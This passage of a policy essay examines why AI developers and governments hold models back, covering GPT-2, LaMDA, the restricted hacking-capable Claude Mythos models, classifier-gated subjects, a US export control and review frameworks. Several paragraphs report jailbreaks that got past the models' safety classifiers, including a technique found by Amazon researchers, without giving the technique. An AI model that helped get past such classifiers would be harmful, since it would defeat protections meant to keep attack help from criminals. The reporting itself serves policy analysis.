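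Drug companies also had little reason to try. A vaccine one month sooner would have benefited society enormously, but Pfizer would not have sold many more doses, because demand was not changing that quickly. So g, the gain to whoever went first, was small. Korzekwa regards this as the biggest reason to doubt that such cases show people resisting a strong temptation. A leading AI company can charge for most of what its model does, so its temptation is far greater.

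Britain eventually ran the first COVID-19 challenge trial. The team, led by Imperial College London, received ethical approval in February 2021, two months after the country began vaccinating the public. It put drops containing a small amount of virus into the noses of 36 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 29. Of the 34 with usable results, 18 became infected, and none fell seriously ill. The trial studied how the infection develops and did not test a vaccine. Committees relaxed the norm for young people at low risk, but by then doctors had learned more about treating the disease, and it was too late to gain most of the time that an earlier challenge trial could have saved.

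### Face search

A face search engine takes a photograph of a stranger and finds other pictures of the same person online, often with a name attached. In May 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said that the company had built this technology and withheld it. One worry was that a stalker or a dictator would use it. Schmidt knew of no other product that Google had built and then decided to stop.

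Few organisations could have built such a product in 2011. A few years later, academics had published much better methods of face recognition, and social media sites contained billions of photographs that a simple program could copy. Clearview AI, a start-up founded in 2017, used both to build such a product. When Kashmir Hill of *The New York Times* exposed the company in January 2020, it had collected more than three billion pictures and told customers that over 600 law enforcement agencies had begun using its product in the past year.

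Google did not follow Clearview. It did not sell identifications to police forces, so it lost no business to Clearview and c was close to zero. But police could buy the product from Clearview within nine years of Schmidt's statement, since norms among large companies could not stop a small one with no reputation to protect.

Courts and regulators have since restored part of the limit. In 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit by agreeing not to sell its database to most private companies in the United States, and privacy regulators in several European countries have fined it. It continued to sell to police. Another company, PimEyes, sells face search to the public for a monthly fee.

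### GPT-2 and LaMDA

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton thought from the start that restraint by a single laboratory could not achieve much. TechTalks' *Why OpenAI’s fake news warnings are a bit overblown* (2019) quotes him as calling GPT-2 a "science-as-usual step forward" that any of tens of equally strong groups might have made within a month or two. In August, two graduate students at Brown University published their own version of the full model, which they said anyone could reproduce for about $50,000 of computing.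 OpenAI had delayed access to such a model by roughly six months, and it lifted its own limit three months after the students' release.

Google's experience with LaMDA fits the game more closely, because a rival threatened its main business. Google presented LaMDA, a conversational model, in May 2021 but kept it from the public, partly because false or offensive answers would damage a company that people trusted for information. Two of its engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left that year to found their own chatbot company, Character.AI.

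OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In December, Google executives were still telling employees that the company had more reputation to lose than a start-up. But a popular chatbot might replace web searches, and Google earned most of its money from advertising beside those searches. In February 2023 Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, and in March it opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain. Less than four months after ChatGPT appeared, Google had abandoned its policy of holding back, which it had kept for almost two years. LaMDA had not become much more truthful in those months, but holding back now put more revenue at risk, and releasing a flawed chatbot would bring less blame because OpenAI had already released one.

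### Claude Mythos Preview

No major developer withheld another model as too dangerous for the public until 7 April 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. That day, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The concern was that the model could be used for hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

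To attack software, someone has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something the software's owner never intended. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, by the programmer Willison (2026), describes an experiment in which Anthropic asked its models to write exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, its best public model at the time, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

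Anthropic gave the model to organisations that could use it to repair their software before attackers had anything similar. The first group included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 others that maintain important software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million of free use. A week later OpenAI also restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with strong hacking abilities, but less tightly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave it to hundreds of organisations at once and promised to admit thousands more within weeks.

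Anthropic intended the restriction to be temporary. It said in April that it hoped eventually to offer models of this class to all its users, once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. Anthropic therefore admitted about 150 more organisations to the project from over 15 countries, including many in power, water, health care and communications. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the main difficulty had become checking and repairing them.

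### From a withheld model to withheld subjects

On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale. It sold the model in two versions that differ only in their safeguards.

| Model | Available from | Available to | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Requests passed to a weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | $25 / $125 | None |
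| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Anyone | $10 / $50 | Cybersecurity, most biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | Organisations that already had Mythos Preview | $10 / $50 | As for Fable 5, except cybersecurity |

Separate AI systems called classifiers examine each request to Fable 5. If a classifier detects one of the restricted subjects, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. According to Anthropic, this happens in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, and in the rest Fable 5 performs practically as well as Mythos 5. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that Fable 5 is designed to give worse answers to questions about building cutting-edge AI.

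Until 9 June, the cap kept the whole model from nearly everyone. Tax advisers and game designers had no more access to it than criminals did. Afterwards, most customers could use all the ability they needed, and the deployment gap remained only in a few subjects, where it was still large. Anthropic's safety report for the two models finds that Fable 5, with its safeguards on, does about as well on hacking tasks as Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 scores far higher. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos wrote an exploit for a published flaw in the core of Windows in only 31 minutes.

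The 5 percent figure is an average, and the cap affects some users far more than others. Suppose biologists and chemists account for 2 percent of all sessions and 90 percent of theirs go to the weaker model. They would lose nearly all the benefit of Fable 5 but add only 1.8 percentage points to the average. Anthropic acknowledged that it had made the classifiers too broad and said it preferred this to releasing the model later. It planned to narrow them and to give selected biologists a version without the limits on biology.

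Anthropic had released Opus 4.8, the weaker model, only in May, and Fable 5 scored just 5 percent higher overall in tests by Vals AI, a company that compares models, according to The Straits Times. Outside hacking and a few scientific tasks, a customer whose request went to Opus 4.8 got a model only a few weeks behind Fable 5.

Narrowing the cap made it cheaper to keep, since Anthropic could earn money from programmers, lawyers and analysts while it withheld the abilities most likely to cause a catastrophe. In the game, this reduces c, because a rival that releases a similar model takes only the customers who want help with restricted subjects. A company can afford this restraint for much longer than it can keep its best product off the market.

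A cap on subjects is also easier to break. If only 200 organisations have a model, an outsider has to steal it or deceive one of them, but if anyone can use it, a jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that gets past the classifiers) is enough. Testers whom Anthropic rewarded for finding flaws spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a jailbreak that worked on everything, but Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards one in a short initial trial. Anthropic thinks it probably cannot prevent such jailbreaks completely and aims to make them slow and expensive enough for its staff to notice first, so it began keeping records of all business customers' use of the models for 30 days.

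A US export-control order interrupted access to both models later in June. In October, Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for security professionals, who can apply to use its most capable models with fewer blocks, so the limit on hacking now depends on who the customer is as well as what they ask.

### Marketing or caution

Critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger to attract attention. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, describes the pattern as "scare, hype, release" and traces it to GPT-2. Several people who worked on the GPT-2 announcement, including Dario Amodei, later founded Anthropic. Marcus notes that the company's valuation jumped after the April warning and that two months later the company no longer considered the model too dangerous to sell. South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) put the valuation at $965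 billion, above OpenAI's, when both companies were preparing to go public.

Other sceptics accepted that the model was dangerous but doubted that the danger was new. Peter Swire, who teaches cybersecurity at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that the announcement was "a PR success, if nothing else", and that many colleagues saw the model as more of the same. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, points out that the model's score on a benchmark of software flaws had risen from 66.6 to 83.1 percent, a useful but incremental gain. By that measure Mythos Preview failed about half as often as its predecessor. But a benchmark average can rise gradually while one difficult step goes from nearly impossible to routine, and the Firefox experiment, in which successes rose from 2 to 181, suggests a much larger change in the skill that matters most to an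 attacker.

Evidence from outside the company partly supports the warning. The AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview completed 73 percent of its expert-level hacking tasks. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. But the simulated networks it attacked had almost no defences. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared this to a footballer scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. Willison agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to create excitement. But he thought the caution was justified in this case, partly because maintainers of Linux and other widely used software had independently said they were receiving a flood of accurate, AI-written reports of flaws.

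On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. On 9 June, it described its safeguards as robust enough. A final round of tests that week may have shown that they were, the company may have lowered its standard slightly because it wanted to sell the model, or the earlier statement may already have been out of date when it appeared.

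A shortage of computing capacity may also have contributed. Anthropic expected so much demand for Fable 5 that it planned to remove the model from ordinary subscriptions after two weeks and charge separately for its use until more capacity was available. A company that cannot serve everyone gives up less revenue by withholding an expensive model. Mythos Preview cost two and a half times as much per token as the June models, which would have made it harder to offer widely in April regardless of its dangers.

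The danger was probably real, and the warning probably also helped the company. The motive matters less than it might seem in judging how long such a cap can last. A company that withholds a model for publicity will release it when the publicity has served its purpose, and a cautious company will release it when its own staff are satisfied with the safeguards. In both cases the company sets the standard, can change it, judges whether it has been met, and profits if it decides that it has. AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, who accuses Anthropic of dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself.

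### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's classifiers, so a developer that wants to limit such a model has to change the model itself. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it introduced on 23 October 2026. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and from the simulated tasks the model practised on, but kept general programming. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company did not want its downloadable models to advance the frontier of hacking ability.

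Moonshot also trained a similar version without the cuts to measure their effect. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's test, in which models had to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
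| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But they removed only 9.5 of the 57.2 points the new model would otherwise have gained over the old one, or about a sixth. Much of a model's hacking ability seems to come from general skill at reading code, planning and persisting with long tasks, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The cuts may also have come too late to do more. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training added, so it started with whatever K3 had already learned.

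Moonshot lost little by its restraint. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent, almost level with Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4. The company's standard also depends on its rivals, so its limit rises whenever one of them publishes a stronger model. The cuts put K3.1 Pro just below DeepSeek's model, which was already free to download and which K3.1 Pro would otherwise have overtaken. If DeepSeek or anyone else publishes a model that solves 95 percent of the tasks, Moonshot could release one that solves 94 percent and still keep its promise not to extend the frontier.

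Moonshot said it would publish the parameters by 4 November. Once people have downloaded them, Moonshot cannot withdraw the model, monitor its use or add safeguards. Anyone with suitable data and computers can then train it further on the material that Moonshot removed. Even without that material, the model is good at hacking. In December, the AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the institute's earlier ones, although neither completed the hardest. In June, Anthropic had offered Mythos 5 only to organisations it had approved.

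## Government control over the release of AI models

For three days in June 2026, Anthropic alone decided who could use its two newest models. Then, on the evening of Friday 12 June, it received a letter from the US Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, which was on general sale, and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone.

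A government could in principle solve the problem that ended Google's restraint over LaMDA, because a rule that binds every company prevents rivals from taking customers from a company that holds back. In 2026, the American government instead acted against one company and then made a request of another, while maintaining that its policy was voluntary.

### The order of 12 June

When President Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked the previous administration's main order on AI safety. Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview in April 2026 led officials to reconsider. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which opens with a refusal to stifle innovation through "overly burdensome regulation". It told security agencies to design a classified test of models' hacking ability and,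 by 1 August, to write a voluntary framework that would give the government up to 30 days to examine a new model before its release. Forlini (2026) points out in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the order did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later. Officials had tried to persuade the company to wait, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the finding, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Wheatley's *White House forces Anthropic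 to disable new frontier models* (2026).

David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, and that Amodei had declined. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described the export control as a last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official had accused Anthropic of "recklessness".

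Anthropic replied the same night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that if this justified a recall, no developer could release anything new. Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws in tests. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5.

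Anthropic ran those tests itself, but they cover models on public sale, and Amazon took part in the review. If the results are right, the order removed almost no hacking ability from the market. Officials could have made a better case from British evidence. Xander Davies of the AI Security Institute wrote on 9 June that its testers had obtained harmful answers to single questions from Fable 5 within hours. After two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack. Wheatley found no clear sign that this work influenced the order.

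Some critics suspected that a grudge against Anthropic motivated the export control. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with the company since February over the department's attempt to label it a "supply chain risk", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export control. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. Hostility may have made officials quicker to act, but their treatment of OpenAI two weeks later suggests they were also worried about the technology.

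The two sides settled quickly. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for tests. On 26 June, officials let about 100 American companies and federal agencies resume using Mythos 5. On 30 June, they lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", although the executive order had said the government would not require approval.

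### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

On 24 June, while Anthropic's models were still unavailable, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government wanted the company's next model, GPT-5.6, to go first to a short list of trusted partners. He said officials would be "approving access customer by customer". The request came out of talks with the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, calls it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

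OpenAI complied. On 26 June, the day it had planned a public launch, it gave the model to about 20 organisations. The government had approved each by name, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, but OpenAI did not publish the list. In its announcement, the company objected that such a process keeps the best tools from users and should not become the long-term default. It also said it was carrying out further tests during the preview. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the Commerce Department cleared a public launch after its Center for AI Standards and Innovation had run more tests of its own. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July.

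| Model | First release | Government restriction | General use | Length of restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June, to anyone | No access from 12 June | 9 June, and again from 1 July | 19 days |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June, to approved organisations | No access from 12 June | Not offered | 14 days for about 100 American organisations, longer for others |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June, to about 20 organisations | Government approval of each customer | 9 July | 13 days |

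OpenAI could legally have refused, but a simple comparison suggests why it complied. If complying loses d days of sales, and refusing brings, with probability p, an order that stops sales for s days, then complying loses fewer expected days of sales when p is greater than d ÷ s. OpenAI lost 13 days and Anthropic lost 19, so on those figures p would have to exceed 68 percent. But nobody at OpenAI knew on 24 June that Anthropic's suspension would end so soon, and that uncertainty made the request nearly as effective as an order. A company that feared losing 100 days of sales would comply if it put the chance of an order above 13 percent.

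### Why an export control stopped domestic sales

Export controls normally limit what companies may send abroad, including technical information as well as physical goods. The Commerce Department administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately by writing to it privately, without publishing a draft rule or inviting comments. It had used these "is informed" letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, and the letter to Anthropic took the same form.

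As written, the letter left American citizens and lawful permanent residents free to use both models, but Anthropic cut them off too because it could not reliably separate them from everyone else. Suppose 100 million people use a model, half of them foreign nationals, and a nationality check is right 99% of the time. The check would still admit 500,000 foreign nationals, and each could put the company in breach of the order. Business customers were even harder to sort because many had built the models into their own software. A foreign employee might use Fable 5 through a sales tool without knowing it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned clients to check for this risk.

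The order therefore affected Americans only because users' citizenship was not verified. A developer that verified every user's citizenship could obey a similar order and continue to sell to Americans. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it restricted internal use, which rules about sale rarely do. Rozenshtein points out that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

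The legal basis was doubtful. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied it to the nationals of every foreign country. The larger problem is that using a model may not count as exporting it. A customer sends a question and receives an answer but never obtains the model's parameters. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not adequately cover it.

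The department could respond that access to a model slowly gives away the technology, because a foreign laboratory can ask it millions of questions and train its own model on the replies. But the *Harvard Law Review* essay notes that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests another theory, in which answers count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build a cyberweapon. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would support a ban on the entire model only if the safeguards did not work, which was the point in dispute.

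The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic had obeyed within hours, so doubts about the order's legality did not weaken the restriction in the less than three weeks it lasted. Such doubts would matter much more for a restriction meant to last years, because the people it harmed would have time to win in court.

### The unpublished framework

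The White House presented its testing framework to companies on 4 August. The companies at the meeting, which included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). The administration did not publish the framework. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to ...", an official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The threshold at which a model falls under the executive order is classified, and officials share it with developers only "as appropriate".

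Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the framework's contents, citing people briefed on the meetings. The framework exempts open models and covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but it does not clearly define either condition. During a review of up to 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with limited employee access, and logs would record who used it. Several offices would take part, with no single agency in charge.

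Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they would release. This makes the tests more informative, because safeguards and late training can change what a model will do. It also makes the delay longer, because a company that submitted an earlier version could finish the product while officials tested it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places the 30 days before release to "other trusted partners", such as operators of power grids. If those partners then get their own period before everyone else, the public will wait longer than a month. The same analysis warns that a voluntary system has gaps whenever a major developer declines to join.

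Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling", Forlini reported. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News. On 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments.

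Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". No act of Congress requires a licence, meaning prior permission, for an AI model, and the executive order states that it does not create such a requirement. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that the government nevertheless does what a licensing authority does: it sets the standard a model must meet, chooses who gets early access and decides when the public may have the model. The penalty on Anthropic gives other companies a reason to ask first. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had similarly called the executive order an involuntary preapproval system when Trump signed it, before either model was restricted.

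The description fits June and July well. OpenAI changed its launch, officials vetted the customers, and the department announced when the limit ended. It is less certain whether the description fits the months since August, because outsiders cannot see whether a company has refused a review or what happened afterwards. An ordinary licensing system, such as the one for nuclear reactors, has published standards and a way to challenge a refusal. Conner warns that without them a president could give one political party the newest models before an election, or hold back a company that competes with one the president's family had invested in. Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants Congress to require disclosure and review by the courts.

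A framework that rests on an executive order and private understandings is also easy to abandon. This president or the next could end it in a day, and the companies could stop cooperating if they began to doubt they would be penalized for refusing.

### The accord of 29 September

The White House then moved away from controlling the release of models. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers to artificial intelligence. Under the accord, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should monitor their abilities and behaviour, have a second internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and report to an independent committee of its board. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes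 that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. None of the accord's four layers obliges a company to delay or withhold a model. An auditor who finds a serious fault reports it to the board, which must ensure the company fixes it, but the directors answer to shareholders who profit from the release.

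### What Congress might require

Three proposals in Congress would put the government's power over releases into law, but none had passed by 4 December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

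Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest on release, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block a model but sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

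When the regulator does nothing, a model that needs approval stays off the market, whereas a regulator with only a power to block lets it go on sale. Suppose the regulator has enough staff to test ten models a year and developers submit fifteen. If it only has power to block, five models a year go on sale untested. If every model needs approval, the queue grows by five each year. After three years, fifteen models are waiting, and a new submission faces a delay of eighteen months. An approval requirement can thus create a growing deployment gap that legislators did not intend, unless the law sets a deadline for decisions or the regulator gets more staff. The lopsided incentives that Korzekwa describes among nuclear regulators would also tend to widen the gap.

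The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would also affect the condition for deployment by raising expected liability (L). A developer might therefore keep a model off the market even if the regulator would have allowed it. The size of that effect depends on how easily victims could prove that a model caused their loss.

### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed AI law in any large market, but it does not require approval for general-purpose models. Since August 2025 it has required developers to document how they built these models. Developers of the most powerful models must also notify the European Commission, test for and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York.

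The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. For a company earning at Anthropic's third-quarter rate for a full year, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The law's separate duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Parliament and the member states have since backed the later dates.

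Europeans have received some AI products late, mostly because of privacy and competition laws. Google's Bard reached the EU only in July 2023, almost four months after its American launch, because Ireland's privacy regulator had asked for more information. Apple launched Apple Intelligence in the United States in October 2024 and brought it to European iPhones about five months later. It blamed the delay on the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes large companies open their products to rivals. Meta's licences for some open-weight models that process images as well as text, including the one for Llama 4 in April 2025, deny companies based in the EU the right to use the models.

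The companies made these decisions themselves, and a company that dislikes a law has a reason to exaggerate its effects. Compliance cost (C in the inequality) is higher in Europe, but the value of 450 million potential customers is also high, so most products arrive after a few months of legal work. Meta gives its open-weight models away, so it loses little direct revenue by excluding Europeans, which may explain why its restriction lasted longer.

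China comes closer to licensing. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, which in practice covers chatbots. Baidu demonstrated its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until 31 August. Under a 2024 technical standard for the assessment, at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a set of permitted questions, so that a company cannot pass with a model that refuses everything.

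Chinese authorities had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, so the registration system has not kept chatbots scarce. It mainly targets political and other prohibited content. A model that proves theorems or writes software better than any other can pass as easily as a weak one if it avoids that content. The rules also exempt research and services that a company does not offer to the public in China, including internal use.

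### What the controls capped, and for how long

The June order was the only one of these measures to take a frontier model away from people who were already using it. For 19 days it lowered the general capability available to Anthropic's customers, but only to that of Opus 4.8, which the company had released in May. Mowshowitz converted Anthropic's internal lead into time using a rate of about 1.5 index points a month. At that rate, 19 days of progress amounts to roughly one point. The restriction on GPT-5.6 limited which customers could use it. Twenty organisations had the whole model 13 days before everyone else.

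Fable 5 returned with a stricter classifier for software flaws, so the restriction that outlasted the order was limited to one subject. Anthropic said it would refine the classifier, so even this limit may have loosened. But a narrow cap is easier for both governments and companies to maintain. A government that wants a lasting cap would probably do better to demand stronger safeguards in one subject than to keep a popular model off the market.

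If the August framework works as its participants described it, and officials finish each review on time, it delays each reviewed model by about a month but does not cap the capability of released models. The makers of important software can use that month to fix flaws before attackers can use the new model to find them.

Officials had their own reasons to end the restrictions quickly. Rozenshtein observes that a long ban on a frontier model could have weakened confidence in the American AI industry, which the administration wanted to lead the world. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, argues that each unpredictable pause pushes developers and foreign governments towards cheaper Chinese models that are nearly as good. The FAA faced no comparable pressure when it banned supersonic flight over the United States in 1973, because no foreign airline could offer Americans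 a faster trip from New York to Los Angeles.

Because the framework is secret, its effect is hard to measure. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic has released Fable 5.2, but customers could not tell on release day whether either model had been ready a month earlier.

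## Limits on particular uses: medicine, driving, schools and therapy

The law can bar a publicly available model from particular uses. Anyone can ask a chatbot which blood-pressure drug would suit them, but a pharmacist will not dispense the drug on the chatbot's recommendation, because American states let only licensed people prescribe. The law leaves the model's capability unchanged and limits only how its answer can be used.

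Lawmakers can limit particular uses of AI in several ways. A licensing law reserves an act, such as prescribing drugs or practising psychotherapy, for qualified people. Product approval keeps a tool off the market until a regulator has examined it. A ban forbids a use outright, usually in a certain place or for a certain group. Liability leaves the use legal but makes someone pay damages when it causes harm. Approval adds to compliance cost and lawsuits add to expected liability, while a ban or a licensing law stops the sale no matter how profitable it would be.

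These rules are easier to maintain than controls on releasing models, because the regulator does not have to know which model is the most capable or revise a threshold as models improve. A medical board, for example, only has to check who signed a prescription.

### Medicine

In the United States, software that diagnoses or treats disease generally counts as a medical device, and its maker needs Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorisation to sell it. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* counts 1,614 AI devices on the agency's list, 163 more than a year earlier. As of September 2026, none used generative AI or a large language model. Approvals have grown quickly but mostly in specialties that rely on images, according to a July study covered in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*.

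The usual route to approval helps to explain this. When the list had 1,247 devices, 96 percent had come through a procedure called 510(k), according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. Under 510(k), the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The maker of a program that outlines tumours on a scan can cite an earlier program that did the same. A model that answers any medical question has no predecessor to cite, and nobody can test all its possible answers. Horowitz (2026), in *States are writing their own playbook*, reported that the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in August, under which it would weigh a tool's autonomy and potential for error, but that it is too early to know what rules will follow.

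Utah has gone furthest towards letting software prescribe. In January 2026 the state announced a programme in which an AI system from the company Doctronic would renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls it the country's first state-approved programme of its kind. Instead of licensing the software, Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic if the company kept to a contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), which adds that physicians would review the output for the first 250 patients.

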